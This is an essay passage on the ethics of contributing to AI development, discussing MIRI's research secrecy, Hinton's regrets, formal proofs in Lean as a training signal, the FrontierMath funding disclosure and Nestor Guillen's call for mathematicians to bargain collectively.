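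### Keeping the research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley that has long warned about dangerous AI, took the opposite course. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. The institute feared its ideas about how to make AI safe might also help others make it more powerful. Soares also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each idea was safe to share.

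This policy suits general results in one way, because an institute that can't predict how people will use an idea doesn't need to if it keeps nearly everything private. But the policy also withholds useful ideas. Outsiders could not build on the private research or point out its mistakes, and donors had to take its value on trust.

In December 2020 the institute said that the main research it had begun in 2017, much of it private, had largely failed. In 2024 it announced that it was putting policy and public warnings ahead of technical research. There is no sign that secrecy caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails. Outsiders also can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm, because they don't know what the institute would have published. Publishing RLHF at least let other people find its faults.

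The institute had an easier choice than a large company would, because it had few employees and no products, and its leaders already thought most of the field was going in the wrong direction. A company that keeps a powerful method private usually goes on using it, so secrecy keeps the method from competitors and critics but not from customers.

### Hinton's regret

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at the end of his career, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *The New York Times* reported that a part of him regretted his life's work. His "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it is true of his best-known paper. In 1986 he and two colleagues showed how useful backpropagation could be for training neural networks. The method works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections accordingly. Others had already worked out the mathematics,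 including the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. The excuse is less convincing for the following decades, when Hinton kept working on neural networks while most of the field ignored them.

In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to Canada, partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. The move kept him out of military research, but backpropagation had already been published in a journal that anyone could read.

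After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, Hinton said there were two kinds of regret. One is guilt about something you knew at the time was wrong, and the other is about something you would do again in the same circumstances, though it may turn out badly. He said he felt the second kind. That seems accurate, since someone working in 1986 can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing chatbots. He still took on a duty to warn people, and he was unusually well placed to do it.

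### How mathematicians contribute without knowing it

Hinton knew that he was working on AI, but many mathematicians have helped to build it without meaning to, especially those who write machine-checked proofs. They write each step in a formal language, and a program such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. Hundreds of volunteers have contributed to Lean's main library of mathematics, mostly because they wanted proofs that people could trust.

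Such a program is also an ideal examiner for an AI system. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of proving each of 1,000 theorems on any one attempt. If it makes 100 independent attempts at each theorem, it will prove about 870 of them at least once, because

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.87

Lean automatically picks out the correct proofs, so nobody has to read any of the 100,000 attempts. Engineers train the model on the correct proofs, its success rate goes up, and they repeat the process with harder theorems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* calls this an "effectively unlimited source of feedback". It adds that companies often assume the skills a model learns from proofs will extend to reasoning in general, and that some of the resulting models are on sale for uses that include warfare and surveillance.

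Its signatories say that many mathematicians did not expect their work to become entangled in this. That is a good excuse for someone who formalised a theorem in algebra in 2018, but a weak one for someone who starts today. Still, a mathematician who stops now would probably deny the companies very little, because they already have the library and their models can write new proofs on their own.

Formal proofs are also worth having. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a difficult theorem whose proof he wasn't completely sure of. They confirmed it in 2022. The same technique can show that software does what its designers intended. A mathematician who abandoned it to keep it from AI companies would lose a way to protect people from faulty programs, including those written by AI.

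The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath knew they were helping to test AI, but many did not know that OpenAI was funding it. Epoch AI, a research group, recruited more than 60 of them to write very hard problems with answers a computer could check. It launched the test in November 2024 and revealed OpenAI's funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

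Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted it was a mistake not to tell the contributors. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch held some back to check the results.

The harm here was mostly to the contributors' freedom to choose. Some might have happily worked for OpenAI and others might have refused, but they couldn't decide without knowing who was paying. Like Grothendieck, they could have asked, though they might not have got a full answer. A mathematician can reduce this risk by asking for the funder's name in writing before she sends in a problem, and declining if nobody will give it.

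### Guillen's new deal

Refusing one commission does nothing about the theorems that companies already use. In *It Is Time for a New Deal for Mathematics*, Nestor Guillen (2026) therefore wants mathematicians to bargain together. He argues that the big AI companies built their wealth and power partly from ideas that mathematicians gave to the public, and have used that power in harmful ways. He thinks mathematicians were sometimes naive and sometimes apathetic in trusting other people to use their ideas responsibly. He complains that mathematicians get "an occasional free month of ChatGPT or Claude" while politicians now get tens of millions of dollars in campaign donations.

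He traces the problem to an arrangement that the engineer and government adviser Vannevar Bush promoted in the United States at the end of the Second World War. The government paid for basic research, universities did it, and companies developed the results. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted the government to own any patents from research it funded, but Bush opposed him and won. Scientists got steady funding but lost their say over what companies did with their ideas.

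Guillen admits he has no complete replacement. He suggests that the public could own part of any company that relies on federally funded research, or that the government could charge such companies a licence fee or put a special tax on large technology companies. In the meantime, he asks mathematicians to start by emailing three or four colleagues they trust, and to write for the public and talk to lawyers and policymakers.

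A tax suits general mathematics better than Kilgore's plan, because patents mostly don't cover theorems. It would also avoid the problem of many hands, since nobody would have to work out how much of a chatbot's profit came from linear algebra. But a tax would change who gets the money, not how the models are used. A government that taxed AI companies heavily could still use Claude to choose targets. To change that, mathematicians would need allies who want rules about uses as well as a share of the profits.

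Their bargaining power is also uncertain now that AI systems can do research mathematics. Guillen answers that the public will still need people who can explain, predict and control these systems, and who don't work for the companies that sell them. This is the strongest part of his essay, because a court or a parliament may listen to independent experts even if the companies ignore them.

It is also a reason for some mathematicians to keep working on AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which uses some of the same ideas as the transformer, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which biologists can look up for free. Guillen used a language model to criticise drafts of his essay and found some of the criticism helpful. Other research could make AI less dangerous, such as by finding ways to tell when a model is relying on out-of-date records. Someone needs to work that out before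 the next list of targets is drawn up, and a mathematician who can do it may do more good than one who stays away from AI.
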